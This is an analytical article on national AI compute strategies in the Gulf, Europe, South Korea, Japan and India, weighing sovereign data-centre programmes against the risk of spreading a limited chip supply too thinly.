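Both countries have also released models, but none are near the frontier. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, and G42 released K2 Think, a small reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Humain offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, talks about exporting AI services, and the data centres suit that goal better than competing with OpenAI.

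Critics fear that G42 could rent its compute to Chinese companies, as Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. The November rule on remote access covers large rentals of this kind, but the government has to enforce it. Washington can also change its policy toward the Gulf. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia gave members of Congress a new reason to push for stricter chip laws, and Hancock reports that Gulf governments worry about slower approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the deals will survive because they rest on agreements between governments. He is probably right about the existing orders, but a country that gets its chips through diplomacy remains exposed to changes in US policy.

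### Europe

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. Europe's data centres should reach around two gigawatts by the end of 2026, less than half of what Anthropic alone plans to have. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France, while OpenAI wants 30 gigawatts by 2030. The European total also includes data centres that serve American companies, and some of the announced sites may never open.

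The European Union's main answer is a set of "AI gigafactories", large computing centres funded jointly by public and private money. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven, for about €30 billion in total. That is roughly the price of a single American site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. The Commission's original design, from 2025, called for around 100,000 advanced chips in each centre. Seven centres of that size, using GB300s, would have 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about the same as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

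The seven centres will not be ready soon. Europe 2031 estimates that most of the extra capacity from a decision made in 2026 would come online in 2030 or 2031. With today's chips, the centres would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, a twentieth of OpenAI's target for 2030.

Researchers, companies and public services will share the gigafactories, so no single lab will get all of their compute. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was 16 months behind in August. A whole gigafactory of 100,000 GB300s would give it about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. That might help Mistral train better models for its European customers, but it wouldn't let it catch up with the leaders.

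Europe has one source of leverage that the Gulf lacks, because ASML makes the machines that every advanced chip factory needs. *Europe 2031* imagines European governments using that position to obtain more American chips and raising their share of world compute to 15 per cent by 2031. It doesn't explain what they would do if Washington refused. Withholding the machines would slow production of the chips that Europe wants.

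### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea has the most ambitious of these three programmes. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with over 260,000 GPUs, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. If they are all Blackwell chips, they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and the government's share alone amounts to 7 per cent of that fleet.

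South Korea has a sensible way to avoid spreading public support too thinly. In 2025 it chose five teams to build Korean models with government help, and it planned to drop the weakest after each round. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage survived the first cut in January 2026. The aim was a model 95 per cent as good as the world's best. That is closer to the frontier than most governments try to get, though a model that scores 95 per cent as high on a test can still be well behind.

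Japan's public programme is smaller. The government pays for some of the compute that Japanese developers use. Its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 6,128 H200s, or 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's fleet. Models such as Preferred Networks' PLaMo are designed mainly for the Japanese language.

India's government has gathered more than 38,000 GPUs from private cloud companies and subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers. Even if all of them were H100s, they would equal about 2 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, and many users share them. Sarvam, a start-up that the programme supports, released a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026, with Indian languages as its main strength.

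Private companies have announced much larger sites in two of these countries. Europe 2031 lists a three-gigawatt project and a one-gigawatt project in South Korea, and one three-gigawatt project and two one-gigawatt projects in India. The Indian projects together would match Anthropic's planned capacity for 2026, but Anthropic expects to have far more by the time they are finished. Foreign companies may also use much of the space.

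### Independence, or chips spread too thinly?

The best argument for these programmes is that a country without compute depends on foreign companies and their governments. For example, American export controls cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for part of the summer of 2026. Europe 2031 argues that other governments will hesitate to restrict a region that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. A domestic developer can also work on languages and public services that a company in San Francisco has little reason to care about.

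A country with its own data centres can do all of this without a frontier model, by running open-weight models that are some months behind the best ones and adapting them to its language and laws. MBZUAI did something like this with Qwen. For a hospital or a tax office, a model that nobody abroad can switch off may be worth more than a better one that a foreign supplier controls.

The main argument against the programmes is that they divide a fixed supply. Europe 2031 concedes that hosting more compute in Europe probably wouldn't increase the world's total, because chipmakers are already close to their limits. Suppose that ten countries each secure 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each would have about a seventeenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which is a lag of two years if compute grows fourfold a year. If they pooled their chips, they would have a million H100-equivalents, a little less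 than Anthropic had at that date, and their lag behind OpenAI would be five months. Rhodium Group, a research firm, concludes in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that middle powers will struggle to make credible attempts at technological sovereignty.

The waste is worse if the chips then sit idle, as many did in China's inland hubs. A government that measures success by the number of chips it has bought may not notice that they are unused.

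CNAS wants the United States to export chips "aggressively" to allies and democratic partners, partly because American companies need data centres abroad and partly to put democracies ahead of authoritarian states. The Gulf monarchies are partners but not democracies. Chips in Abu Dhabi that run OpenAI's models still add to the leader's compute. Chips that G42 keeps for itself, however, reduce the supply.

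The Carnegie Endowment proposes that democracies combine their sites, electricity and capital. Most of them could support a lab anywhere near the frontier only if they combined their chips as well. But they would have to agree on which country hosts the cluster and whose company trains the model, and Europe's plan for seven gigafactories suggests that such agreement is hard even within one union. South Korea's contest avoids this problem because a single government decides which companies lose.
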